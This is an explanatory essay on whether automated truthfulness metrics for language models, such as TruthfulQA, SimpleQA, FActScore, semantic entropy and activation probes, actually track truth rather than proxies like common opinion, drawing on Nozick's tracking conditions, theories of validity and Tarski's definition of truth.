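# Do automated truthfulness metrics track truth? Their validity beyond benchmark items

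## How automated truthfulness metrics work

An automated truthfulness metric scores how true a language model's statements are, either individually or overall. A language model writes text by predicting likely continuations of the text before it, and it learns both facts and common errors from the large amounts of human writing it is trained on. Developers use truthfulness metrics to compare models, to filter out doubtful answers and sometimes to reward models during training. Checking by hand is slow because one long answer can contain dozens of factual statements.

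Every automated truthfulness metric compares a statement with a proxy for truth, such as a list of reference answers or a web page, so its score tracks truth only as well as that proxy does.

### Basic terms

A claim is a single statement that someone can judge true or false, such as "Charles Babbage was English", rather than a question or a piece of advice. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, and its answer key is the set of reference answers or labels it treats as correct. A judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct, usually by comparing it with the answer key.

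Researchers report the quality of judges and metrics mostly with two statistics, one of which is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. If a judge and a human reader grade the same 100 answers and agree on 93 of them, the agreement rate is 93%. This rate depends heavily on the mix of items. If 90 of 100 claims are false, a procedure that always returns "false" reaches 90% agreement without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

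AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits metrics that return a number instead of a verdict. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims score 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5, as does the procedure that always returns "false". In both statistics, a "true" claim is one labeled true.

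### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated truthfulness from honesty, and added a third property for a system whose beliefs are correct. With S standing for any statement, their definitions run:

- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

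A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is truthful, but an honest system with mistaken beliefs can still say false things. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who believes what she tells the public, while other staff know it is false.

The case for preferring truthfulness to honesty as a standard is largely practical. An evaluator can check truthfulness by asking whether a statement is true, but checking honesty requires an account of what the system believes, and for many AI systems it is unclear what such an account would look like. A rule that enforced only honesty would also leave a loophole, because a system under pressure to say something false could pass by coming to believe it.

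Under these definitions, a system that states nothing is perfectly truthful, so most benchmarks also measure how much a model answers.

### Scoring against an answer key

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. A claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "seven years of bad luck" is a false answer no matter how many people would give it.

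The benchmark has a multiple-choice version in which the model writes nothing. A program computes the likelihood that the model assigns to each reference answer as a continuation of the question, then takes the share that falls on the true ones:

score = total likelihood of the true answers / total likelihood of all the reference answers

If the true answers have likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01, and the false ones 0.05 and 0.02, the score is 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3. In the other version, the model writes a sentence, and a human or a judge model labels it for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues trained a judge model, GPT-judge, which matched human labels on 90–96% of answers. Because "No comment" counts as truthful, they scored informativeness separately. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant reached 94% and 87%.

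TruthfulQA now matters mainly as the starting point for later benchmarks. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to distinguish the leading models. The paper describes TruthfulQA's successor, SimpleQA, as an industry standard.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. One person wrote each question and its answer, with a supporting link, and a second person answered it independently. Questions were kept only if the two answers matched, though an estimated 3% of the remaining items still contain errors. To score a model, an automated judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one of three grades: correct,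 incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded answers and disagreed with the judge on two, an agreement rate of 99.3%. That rate measures how well the judge applies the reference answers, not whether those answers are correct.

SimpleQA condenses the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares. One is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly (c), and the other is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly (a):

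F = 2ca / (c + a)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and left the rest unattempted. Its accuracy on attempted questions was 28.9 / 65.0, or 44.5%, which gives an F-score of 35.0. GPT-4o (2024) attempted nearly every question, with 38.2% correct and 60.8% incorrect, and had a higher F-score of 38.4. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative score that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for no attempt, and deducts p points for an error. With p set to 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2 points per hundred questions and GPT-4o scores −22.6, which reverses their ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers, which the evaluator has to choose because the answer key doesn't determine it.

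Grading rules also affect scores. When Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, they also removed duplicates, corrected reference answers and revised the judge's instructions. One revision replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions that remained at that stage.

The three-grade scheme is still used. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing the contents of a long context in a model's parameters, applies it to SimpleQA with new wording. Its judge must grade an incomplete answer as incorrect, whereas Wei and colleagues grade an answer as "not attempted" if it omits part of the reference without contradicting it. Scores under the two wordings are therefore not strictly comparable, even on the same questions.

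### Splitting a text into claims and checking each one

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer. For such texts researchers use a pipeline that Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, break into three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims.
2. A search step collects evidence for each claim, from a fixed collection of documents or from a search engine.
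3. A language model, here in the role of verifier, marks each claim as supported or unsupported by that evidence.

The main result is factual precision, the share of the claims in a text r that the verifier counts as supported:

P(r) = S(r) / |C|

Here |C| is the number of claims the pipeline extracts from r, and S(r) is the number of those with the verdict "supported". A text with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a factual precision of 0.75.

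A model could raise this figure by writing only one safe sentence. Later metrics therefore add a recall term, R(r) = min(1, |C| / K), which compares the number of claims with a target K. Rajendhran and colleagues set K to the median number of verifiable claims across model responses. If K is 25, the text with 20 claims has a recall of 0.8, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1@K, is about 0.77. This recall term counts claims regardless of whether they are the facts a reader needed.

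FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks biographies against Wikipedia and reports factual precision. SAFE, from 2024, sends the claims to Google Search and adds the target K. VeriScore, also from 2024, searches the web too, but extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, advice and hypothetical statements. This filter changes the denominator of precision. If a text contains six supported claims, two unsupported claims and two opinions that no page supports, its precision is 6/10 when the opinions count and 6/8 when they don't.

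VeriScore is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues report that scoring an average response of 14 sentences takes about 60 model calls and searches, and roughly 100 seconds. Their metric, VeriFastScore, uses a smaller model to extract and verify all the claims in one pass. They trained that model on claims and verdicts from VeriScore, so it learned to predict VeriScore's verdicts.

Researchers still use FActScore with newer components. To examine how it weights errors, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, ran it with GPT-4o as both splitter and verifier. They took long answers to 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important information in each answer. An answer about the number of planets might say nine instead of eight, while the surrounding detail stayed correct. FActScore dropped by only about 5–7%, because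 it counts the central claim as just one of twenty or thirty. Their alternative metrics use a language model to label each claim's importance to the query, then compute precision over only the vital claims.

### How the splitting changes the score

The formula for factual precision takes the list of claims as given, yet the metric itself produces that list. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was in fact English, and a mathematician and philosopher, with no career in food criticism. Against a reference work that records this, the sentence can receive three quite different scores:

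| Claims that the splitter returns | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician. | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| He was a mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. He was French. | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The top row omits part of the sentence, and each claim in the bottom row combines a true part with a false part. Most readers would prefer the middle row, but a metric produces it only if its splitter happens to divide the sentence that finely.

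Wanner, Ebner and colleagues then measured the effect on real output. They varied only the splitter, using biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. Six splitters prompted a language model with different instructions and examples. Another extracted phrases from a grammatical parse of each sentence and had a language model rewrite them as full sentences. For GPT-4's biographies, the prompted splitters produced between 36.2 and 77.7 claims per text. Factual precision ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% with the prompted splitters and was 35.6% with the parser-based one.

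Much of that last drop comes from poor claims. For example, the parser-based splitter turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia article is unlikely to support. Scores from the other splitters still vary by five percentage points, enough to change the order of models. The splitter that divided text most finely put Alpaca 65B ahead of InstructGPT, at 44.0% against 40.1%, while the one that divided it most coarsely put InstructGPT slightly ahead, at 43.2% against 42.8%. The parser-based splitter moved GPT-4 from first place to third. A factual precision score therefore depends on the splitter as well as the text, and comparisons between models are valid only when the splitter stays the same.

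### Consistency with a source document

Some metrics check a text against a document that the user or developer supplies, such as an article for the model to summarise. These metrics often use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one passage follows from another. The classifier estimates the probability that the document entails each sentence of the output, and the metric combines these probabilities into one score. If three sentences receive 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, their average is 0.65, and the low value shows which sentence lacks support.

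*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of methods for detecting false or unsupported model output, places AlignScore and SummaC in this group. It also lists newer models, such as LettuceDetect, which mark the exact words that the document does not support.

These metrics measure source support, which means that a document backs a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Belikova and Rykov distinguish this from factuality, which they define as consistency with knowledge of the world at a given time. A summary that repeats a wrong date from its source is fully supported, and silently correcting the date would make it more accurate but less supported. Source support may be the right measure for a company that wants summaries to stay within its own documents, but problems arise when someone reads the score as a measure of truth.

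### Comparing repeated samples

Other methods need no answer key or document. They sample several answers to the same question from a model, with some randomness in how it picks words, and measure how much the answers vary. They rely on the assumption that answers vary more when a model is guessing than when it has good information.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this precise. The method samples a set of answers and groups those that have the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" fall together. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread:

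H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of group g, which one can estimate from the share of answers that fall into it. Ten answers with the same meaning give H = 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.50, and five groups of two give 1.61. Low entropy counts as a sign of truth.

Wei and colleagues found evidence for this assumption when they put each SimpleQA question to several models 100 times. For every model, accuracy rose with the frequency of its most common answer. But the method compares an answer only with the model's other answers, which come from the same training. If a misconception is widespread in the training text, the model can repeat it ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov call consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

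### Probes on internal activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and outputs true or false. To build one, researchers collect claims with known labels, run each through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit the classifier to separate the claims labelled true from those labelled false. In the simplest case the probe is a weighted sum followed by a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

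p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and fitting the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. For example, if h = (2, 1), w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1 and the probe returns 0.73. In practice, h contains thousands of activations.

Of all the methods, probes come closest to measuring something like belief, and so to measuring what Evans and colleagues call honesty. But the activation pattern a probe finds may not represent belief, because a probe can be fitted to any pattern that separates the labels. Probes also need access to a model's internals, so they can't be used on most commercial models. According to Belikova and Rykov, they are often tied to one architecture, layer or saved version.

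*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman et al., 2025) introduces a software library of more than 30 methods for predicting truthfulness and compares several of them on the open model LLaMA-3 8B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with an answer key, the probe SAPLMA (2023) reached an AUROC of 0.850 and semantic entropy reached 0.799. On claims from biographies, SAPLMA fell to 0.651 and semantic entropy to 0.682, which reversed their ranking. Longer texts are probably harder for both methods, but the source of the labels also changed. The biography claims had no answer key, so Yaldiz and colleagues took their labels from SAFE, which rates claims by searching the web. The lower figures therefore measure how well each method agrees with another automated truthfulness metric.

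### What stands in for truth

| Family | Examples | What stands in for truth | When a claim scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-key benchmarks | TruthfulQA, SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified | A label or reference answer | It matches the key |
| Splitting and verification | FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore, VeriFastScore | A retrieved page or search result | The verifier finds backing in the retrieved text |
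| Consistency with a source | AlignScore, SummaC, LettuceDetect | A supplied document | The document entails it |
| Comparison of repeated samples | Semantic entropy | The model's other answers | Most of the other answers mean the same |
| Probes | SAPLMA | An activation pattern | The activations resemble those of claims labelled true |

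## Agreeing with an answer key and tracking truth

When a metric agrees with an answer key on 96% of items, that figure measures how often its verdicts match the labels on a fixed list of claims, but doesn't show why they match. A metric tracks truth if its score would change when the truth of the claim changed, and would not change otherwise. A clock that stopped at ten past ten is right at ten past ten, but it doesn't track the time, because it would show the same time an hour later. An evaluator can count agreement from a table of verdicts and labels, but has to infer tracking, because the table doesn't record what the metric would have returned had the facts been different.

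### Nozick's two conditions

The term comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. People can hold true beliefs by luck, and philosophers have looked for a condition that separates such beliefs from knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of part of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposes that a person S knows a claim p when four conditions hold:

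1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

A belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 tracks the truth. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, calls condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence, and explains both in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Sensitivity holds if S doesn't believe p in the closest worlds where p is false, meaning those most like the actual one. Adherence holds if S believes p in nearby worlds where p is true. Remote possibilities don't count, so a belief can track the truth even if an elaborate hoax could have produced it.

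Adherence requires more than S believing a true claim, as Nozick shows with a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Newspapers correctly report that a country's dictator has been assassinated, and then every news outlet falsely denies it. One person misses the denials and still believes the truth. She would have changed her mind like everyone else if she had heard them, so her belief fails adherence. A search-based metric is in a similar position when it happens to retrieve the one accurate page among many false ones, because a slightly different query would have reversed its verdict.

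For a metric, the two conditions become:

- Sensitivity: if p were false, the metric would not score p as true.
- Adherence: if p were true, the metric would score p as true.

Nozick defined tracking for true beliefs, but a metric also has to handle false claims. For a false claim, adherence concerns the verdict the metric would give if the facts were different and the claim were true. Sensitivity requires the verdict to stay the same in nearby situations where the claim is still false. If the metric returns a number, "scores as true" means the number is above a chosen cutoff.

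A metric that checks the true claim "The museum opens at nine" against the museum's own web page probably tracks the truth, because if the museum had decided to open at ten, the page would list ten and the metric would reject the claim. Another metric might accept any claim that a museum opens at nine because most museums do. Both metrics score the same against the answer key on this item, but the second fails sensitivity because it would still accept the claim if the museum opened at ten.

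Whether a metric tracks truth also depends on its surroundings. In a case that Nozick discusses, Henry drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies, his belief fails sensitivity, because if the object hadn't been a barn, it would probably have been a copy, and he would still have believed it was a barn. If the copies are all in another country, his belief may well pass, even though his eyesight is the same. A search-based metric could likewise track truth on topics with few fabricated pages and fail on topics with many, without any change to its code.

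### The causal account of validity

Psychologists face a similar question about whether an intelligence test measures intelligence or only something that correlates with it. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. For a truthfulness metric, the attribute is whether a claim is true, and the result is the score the metric gives that claim.

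Borsboom and colleagues contrast this definition with theories of validity that emphasise correlation. Two quantities can correlate because they share a cause. Ice cream sales and sunburn cases both rise on sunny days, but even a very close match wouldn't make sales a measure of sunburn. An agreement rate is the same kind of statistic as a correlation, so a high rate doesn't establish condition (b).

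Barrington notes that Nozick thought his counterfactual theory was "no great leap" from Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge. But Nozick gave reasons to prefer it to a simple causal condition, which requires that the fact that p help to cause the belief that p. The two conditions can give different results when there is a back-up cause. Suppose a metric accepts a claim because an accurate page reports it, but a second, mistaken page would have led to the same verdict if the claim had been false. The verdict meets the causal condition because the fact helped to cause it, but it fails sensitivity.

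The definition from Borsboom and colleagues is harder to satisfy than that simple condition, because it requires variation in the attribute to produce variation in the score. In psychological testing, this variation is usually between people with different amounts of the attribute, whereas tracking compares a single claim in two situations, one where it is true and one where it is false.

Psychologists and philosophers dispute whether differences between people can count as causes. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) responds to Weinberger's objection that a latent variable (an attribute that researchers infer from scores) can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject. If the same requirement applied to metrics, a change in a claim's truth would have to change that claim's score, which would bring the causal account close to Nozick's.

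The choice matters because the comparison between claims is easier to pass. A metric that simply reports common opinion arguably satisfies condition (b), even though it gets every popular misconception wrong. Most people believe that Paris is in France because it is, so the facts help to cause the opinion and, through it, the score. Across a large set of claims, variation in truth therefore produces some variation in the scores. Nozick's conditions give a separate result for each claim. Common opinion tracks the location of Paris, because people would have believed something else if the city had been elsewhere, but it doesn't track the effects of smashing a mirror, because the superstition about bad luck has persisted regardless of the facts. These counterfactual conditions are more informative for deciding whether to trust a metric on a particular kind of claim.

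### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of a test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) instead treat it as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, so the same benchmark result can support one conclusion but not another. They distinguish conclusions about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from conclusions about a construct, which is abstract and can only be measured through proxies. For example, accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct.

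Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the conclusion that a model can answer such questions, provided that the items cover the three fields well and the result holds in other test settings. To conclude that the model can answer scientific questions in general, an evaluator would also need evidence that GPQA scores predict that ability, such as a correlation with results on real graduate exams. Concluding that the model has general reasoning ability requires the most evidence, because a high score might instead reflect specialised knowledge or memorised answers.

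Conclusions about truthfulness metrics form a similar series:

| Conclusion about a metric | Type | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It matches 96% of the labels in this benchmark | Criterion, measured directly | A count of the matches |
| It would match about 96% of the labels on new questions of the same kind | Criterion, in a new setting | Good coverage and results on fresh items |
| It predicts fact-checkers' verdicts on news stories | A different criterion | A measured relation to those verdicts |
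| It measures truth | Construct | Evidence that its scores depend on truth and not on something correlated with it |

Salaudeen and colleagues require a measure of a construct to have convergent validity, meaning it agrees with other measures of the same attribute, and discriminant validity, meaning it distinguishes that attribute from others. Evaluators usually do little to test the discriminant validity of truthfulness metrics. An evaluator who reports only agreement with the answer key hasn't checked whether the metric can distinguish a true claim from a popular one.

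Truth is an unusual construct because, unlike intelligence, evaluators can look it up for some claims, such as what the capital of France is. Agreement with an answer key measures truthfulness directly only for claims that someone can look up, but the existence of such claims makes it seem like a direct measurement in general.

### The argument from coincident properties

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why high accuracy on such claims can't settle what a metric measures. They were writing about probes, which researchers use to read a model's beliefs from its activations, but the argument applies to any metric that evaluators validate against labels. Its steps are:

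1. To compute an agreement rate, an evaluator needs items whose truth or falsity is already known.
2. These items must therefore be settled, unambiguous factual claims.
3. On such claims, many properties other than truth coincide with truth.
4. A metric that follows one of these properties will have about the same agreement rate as a metric that follows truth.
5. So the agreement rate can't show which property the metric follows.

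The second step excludes many claims. Herrmann and Levinstein list several that can't go into a good test set, including "humans have free will", "most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins" and the claim that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. People would like reliable verdicts on many of these, but no accepted labels exist to check the verdicts against.

For the third step, they name three properties that coincide: being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. A claim usually counts as settled because experts accept it, reference works repeat it and most informed people believe it, so any dataset of settled claims tends to contain claims for which these properties coincide with truth.

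In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on their test claims, none of which contained negations. The probes stopped working reliably when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated claims. Negated claims are easy to add to a dataset, but separating truth from expert acceptance is much harder, because an evaluator needs claims that the experts are wrong about and has to know that they are wrong.

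The argument doesn't show that any particular metric fails to track truth. A low agreement rate on settled claims is still good evidence against a metric, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein keep accuracy as one of four requirements, alongside coherence, uniformity and use. A high rate, however, has several possible explanations.

### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 claims with correct labels, and common opinion is right about 960 of them. Metric A follows truth but makes random errors on 4% of claims. Metric B reports common opinion. Both agree with the key on about 96% of the items:

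| | Opinion is right (960 claims) | Opinion is wrong (40 claims) | All 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | About 922 correct | About 38 correct | About 960 correct |
| Metric B | 960 correct | 0 correct | 960 correct |

Now suppose someone uses both metrics on a new topic where opinion is right about only 60% of claims. Metric A still gives the correct verdict on 96% of them, but metric B's accuracy falls to 60%. Neither metric has changed, and the overall agreement rate did not show that metric B would do worse on the new topic.

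The 40 claims on which opinion and truth differ would have shown that metric A follows truth and metric B follows opinion. A gets about 38 of them right and B gets none. The other 960 claims can't show this, because opinion and truth agree on them. B even looks better on those claims, with 100% correct against A's 96%.

Benchmark developers often remove items on which annotators disagree, to get rid of ambiguous questions and wrong labels. This will probably remove some of the 40 claims too, since people who share the common misconception will dispute the label. If all 40 go, the benchmark will rank B, which follows opinion, above A, which follows truth. Labelling errors can have the same effect. If the people who wrote the key shared the common opinion on those 40 claims, B would match all 1,000 labels and A only about 923.

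In this example, the overall rate also reveals little about intermediate cases. A metric that is right on the 960 claims and on a share s of the other 40 has an overall rate of 96% + 4s percentage points, which ranges from 96% for pure opinion (s = 0) to 100% for perfect truth (s = 1). A metric that recognises a quarter of the misconceptions scores 97%. With 1,000 claims, sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so an evaluator couldn't reliably distinguish this metric from metric B by the overall rate. Reporting the 40 claims separately would show that it gets 10 right and metric B gets none.

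### Objections to the argument

A critic could reply that every inference from a sample has this problem, since any finite set of data fits many rules and scientists draw conclusions anyway. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this is a problem of generalisation, and refer to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule that fits some data will also fit new data.

That theory offers good guarantees when the data are a random sample of the cases of interest. If opinion is wrong on a share d of all claims, the probability that a random sample of n claims contains none of the wrong ones is

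(1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.4 and n = 20, this is about 1 in 27,000, so a small random sample would expose metric B almost every time. But benchmark items aren't a random sample of the claims people want to check. Unsettled claims can't be selected because nobody can label them, and a benchmark of 100,000 settled claims has the same gap as one of 1,000.

The objection is right about claims that resemble those in the benchmark. Metric B gives the correct verdict on 96% of them, and a developer whose users ask only about such claims may not care why. The argument from coincident properties applies when someone uses the metric on other kinds of claims.

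Another objection is that truth is the simplest explanation of high agreement. "True and believed by most Westerners" adds a condition to truth, and scientists normally prefer the hypothesis without the extra condition. Herrmann and Levinstein give this view some support by arguing that representing truth would help a language model predict text. They think this makes it a hypothesis worth taking seriously that models do represent truth, even though developers train them only to predict text and produce answers people like. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and still produced creatures that track truth in some domains.

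However, some properties that coincide with truth on a benchmark don't contain truth as a part. One is "often stated in the training text", which may be easier for a language model to compute than truth because the training text supplies it directly. A property that is simple to describe in English isn't necessarily simple for a classifier to learn. For many metrics, simplicity is irrelevant because their design already determines what they measure. A pipeline that checks claims against search results measures whether documents support the claims, however well its verdicts match a set of labels. Simplicity could help identify what a metric measures only for probes and trained judges, whose workings are less clear, and even there it is only a reason to test for truth first.

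### Whether tracking is too strict

Read literally, Nozick's conditions would disqualify metric A as well. Its errors are random, so for any claim there is a nearby situation in which it makes a mistake. A practical version replaces "would" with probabilities:

- P(scores p as true, if p were true) should be high.
- P(scores p as true, if p were false) should be low.

These two values are 0.96 and 0.04 for every claim under metric A, but they vary by claim under metric B. For the location of Paris, metric B's values are close to 1 and 0 because opinion would follow the facts, but both could be close to 1 for a popular misconception. Averages over a benchmark can hide this difference, so an evaluator needs separate estimates for each kind of claim.

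Philosophers have also found many counterexamples to Nozick's theory. Barrington interprets tracking as a stable causal relation between a fact and a belief, then presents 13 new counterexamples. Most of this literature concerns whether tracking is the same as knowledge. A metric doesn't need to have knowledge, but some of the cases matter for measurement.

In an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations*, Wolff (1998) describes a standard objection to Nozick's theory of knowledge, which is that it allows a person to know "p and q" without knowing q. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory. The same problem arises for a metric that scores the claim "The museum opens at nine, and Napoleon died in 1821" by checking only the opening hours and accepting anything about Napoleon. The easiest way for the claim to be false is for the museum to open at another time. The metric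 would detect that change, so it satisfies sensitivity for the combined claim, but it fails sensitivity for the claim about Napoleon alone. The remedy is to test each part separately, which is another reason to split texts finely before scoring them.

A different difficulty is that a clock can satisfy sensitivity even though nobody should rely on it. Suppose a clock runs backwards and is correct at noon. At one o'clock it shows eleven, and at six it shows six. The six o'clock reading satisfies sensitivity, because at ten past six the clock would have shown ten to six. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends sensitivity against such cases, and against cases in which an untrustworthy informant happens to make a true statement. An evaluator need not resolve the philosophical dispute, because checking the clock at seven, when it shows five, reveals the fault. A pass on one claim therefore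 means little, and a metric should satisfy the conditions across a range of related claims.

Theorems cause more trouble because they could not have been false. In every possible world, 17 × 24 is 408. On the standard possible-worlds reading, a conditional that begins "if this were false" is then automatically true, so any metric that accepts the theorem satisfies sensitivity. Tracking is therefore too easy to satisfy for theorems, since even a metric that accepts every claim meets both conditions. The causal account has the opposite problem. Nozick observed that a causal condition fits mathematical knowledge poorly, since it is unclear how a fact about numbers could cause anything. Read strictly, the condition would mean that no metric could validly measure mathematical truth.

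*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* uses conditionals from relevance logic, in which the "if" part must bear on the "then" part, to avoid paradoxes in the possible-worlds version. A more practical option is to change the claim instead of the world. In this edit test, which also works for ordinary factual claims, an evaluator gives the metric many pairs such as "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" and checks whether it accepts only the correct claim in each. For theorems, the test measures agreement over a set of items, not tracking in Nozick's sense. But because the two claims in each pair are so similar in wording and subject, fewer properties that merely coincide with truth can explain a correct result.

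## What theories of truth require of a measure

A definition of truth states what it is for a claim to be true, while a criterion of truth is a way to find out whether a particular claim is true. The logician Tarski illustrates the difference in *Truth and Proof* with a sentence from school geometry, "the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point". A student can learn from a definition of truth only that this sentence is true if the bisectors always meet and false if they don't. She has to do the geometry to find out which. Definitions in other sciences, such as those of "atom" and "gene", also don't include a test for whether something meets them.

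A truthfulness metric is a criterion, a way to tell whether a claim is true, so it doesn't need to explain what truth is. A definition of truth still constrains the metric, because it rules out some combinations of verdicts whatever the facts are. For example, if a claim and its negation are never both true, a metric that marks both as true is wrong about at least one, and an evaluator can see this without knowing which of the two is true.

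### Convention T

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, set a test that any definition of truth has to pass. His example was:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

On the left, the quotation marks form a name for the sentence. On the right, the sentence appears without them and describes snow. Putting any other sentence in place of the example gives the T-schema:

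"p" is true if and only if p

Convention T requires an adequate definition of truth for a language to entail every instance of this schema. Each instance is a partial definition of truth, covering one sentence. If the sentence is in another language, the right-hand side is its translation, so "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

Together with the facts, these trivial-looking instances determine which sentences are true. Suppose one definition counts "snow is white" as true and another doesn't. Whatever colour snow is, one of them conflicts with the instance above. Any two definitions that satisfy Convention T must therefore agree on every sentence of the language.

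### Answer keys as lists

For a small language, Tarski shows that an adequate definition is easy to write. If the language has exactly 1,000 sentences, which he abbreviates as s1 to s1,000, the definition is a list:

x is true if and only if (x is "s1", and s1) or (x is "s2", and s2) or … or (x is "s1,000", and s1,000)

An answer key for 1,000 claims is a similar list. Even if it has no mistakes, it covers only those claims. Tarski points out that this method can't work for English, because anyone who saw a list of English sentences could easily produce one that wasn't on it.

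Known cases can still rule out a bad definition of truth. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Tarski's Theory of Truth* notes that any proposed definition must count Fermat's Last Theorem as true and its negation as not true, but that nobody knows whether many other sentences are true. Similarly, an answer key can show that a metric is wrong about the listed claims, but not that it is right about the rest.

Unlike Tarski's list, an answer key can become outdated, because it records only which sentences were true when it was written. Tarski's list says that "The museum opens at nine" is true if and only if the museum opens at nine, while the key just labels the sentence "true". If the museum changes its hours, the label may become wrong, but Tarski's definition is still correct.

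For languages with infinitely many sentences, Tarski used a recursive definition, which starts with the simplest sentences and adds rules for building longer ones. In simplified form:

- "n is P" is true if and only if "n" refers to an object and "P" applies to that object.
- "Not A" is true if and only if "A" is not true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if "A" is true and "B" is true.

A finite set of rules can therefore cover sentences that nobody has written yet. General sentences such as "everything is white" need a further step, because they contain expressions such as "x is white", which aren't sentences. Tarski first defined when an object satisfies such an expression, then defined truth in terms of satisfaction.

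### Field's and Putnam's objections to lists

The first of these rules requires an account of what each basic word refers to. Tarski gave this account as another list: "Frankreich" refers to France, "Köln" refers to Cologne, and so on. Field (1972) argues in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* that Tarski therefore reduced truth to reference without explaining reference.

Field compares this with valence, a number that represents how a chemical element combines with others. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined valence by listing each element with its number. The list could be correct for every element without explaining why an atom has its valence. Scientists found that explanation in the physical structure of atoms only in the early twentieth century. Pruss (2009) adds that a person must already have the concept of valence to know what to write on the list.

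Both points apply to answer keys. A key gives labels without showing what makes them correct, and its authors had to judge which claims were true before they could write it. Matching the key therefore doesn't explain why a metric succeeds. An explanation would describe how the facts affect the score. For example, a museum might update its web page and a search engine might then retrieve the new version.

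Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and the Moral Sciences* contains a list with two entries, on which "is the moon" refers to the moon and "is blue" refers to whatever is blue. Putnam objected that lists of this kind would hold whatever the words had meant. If English speakers had used "blue" to mean "square", the word would have referred to square things, but the list would still connect it to blue things. The relation defined by the list is a coincident property because, unlike reference, it doesn't depend on how people use words, and it agrees with reference only while the words keep their actual meanings.

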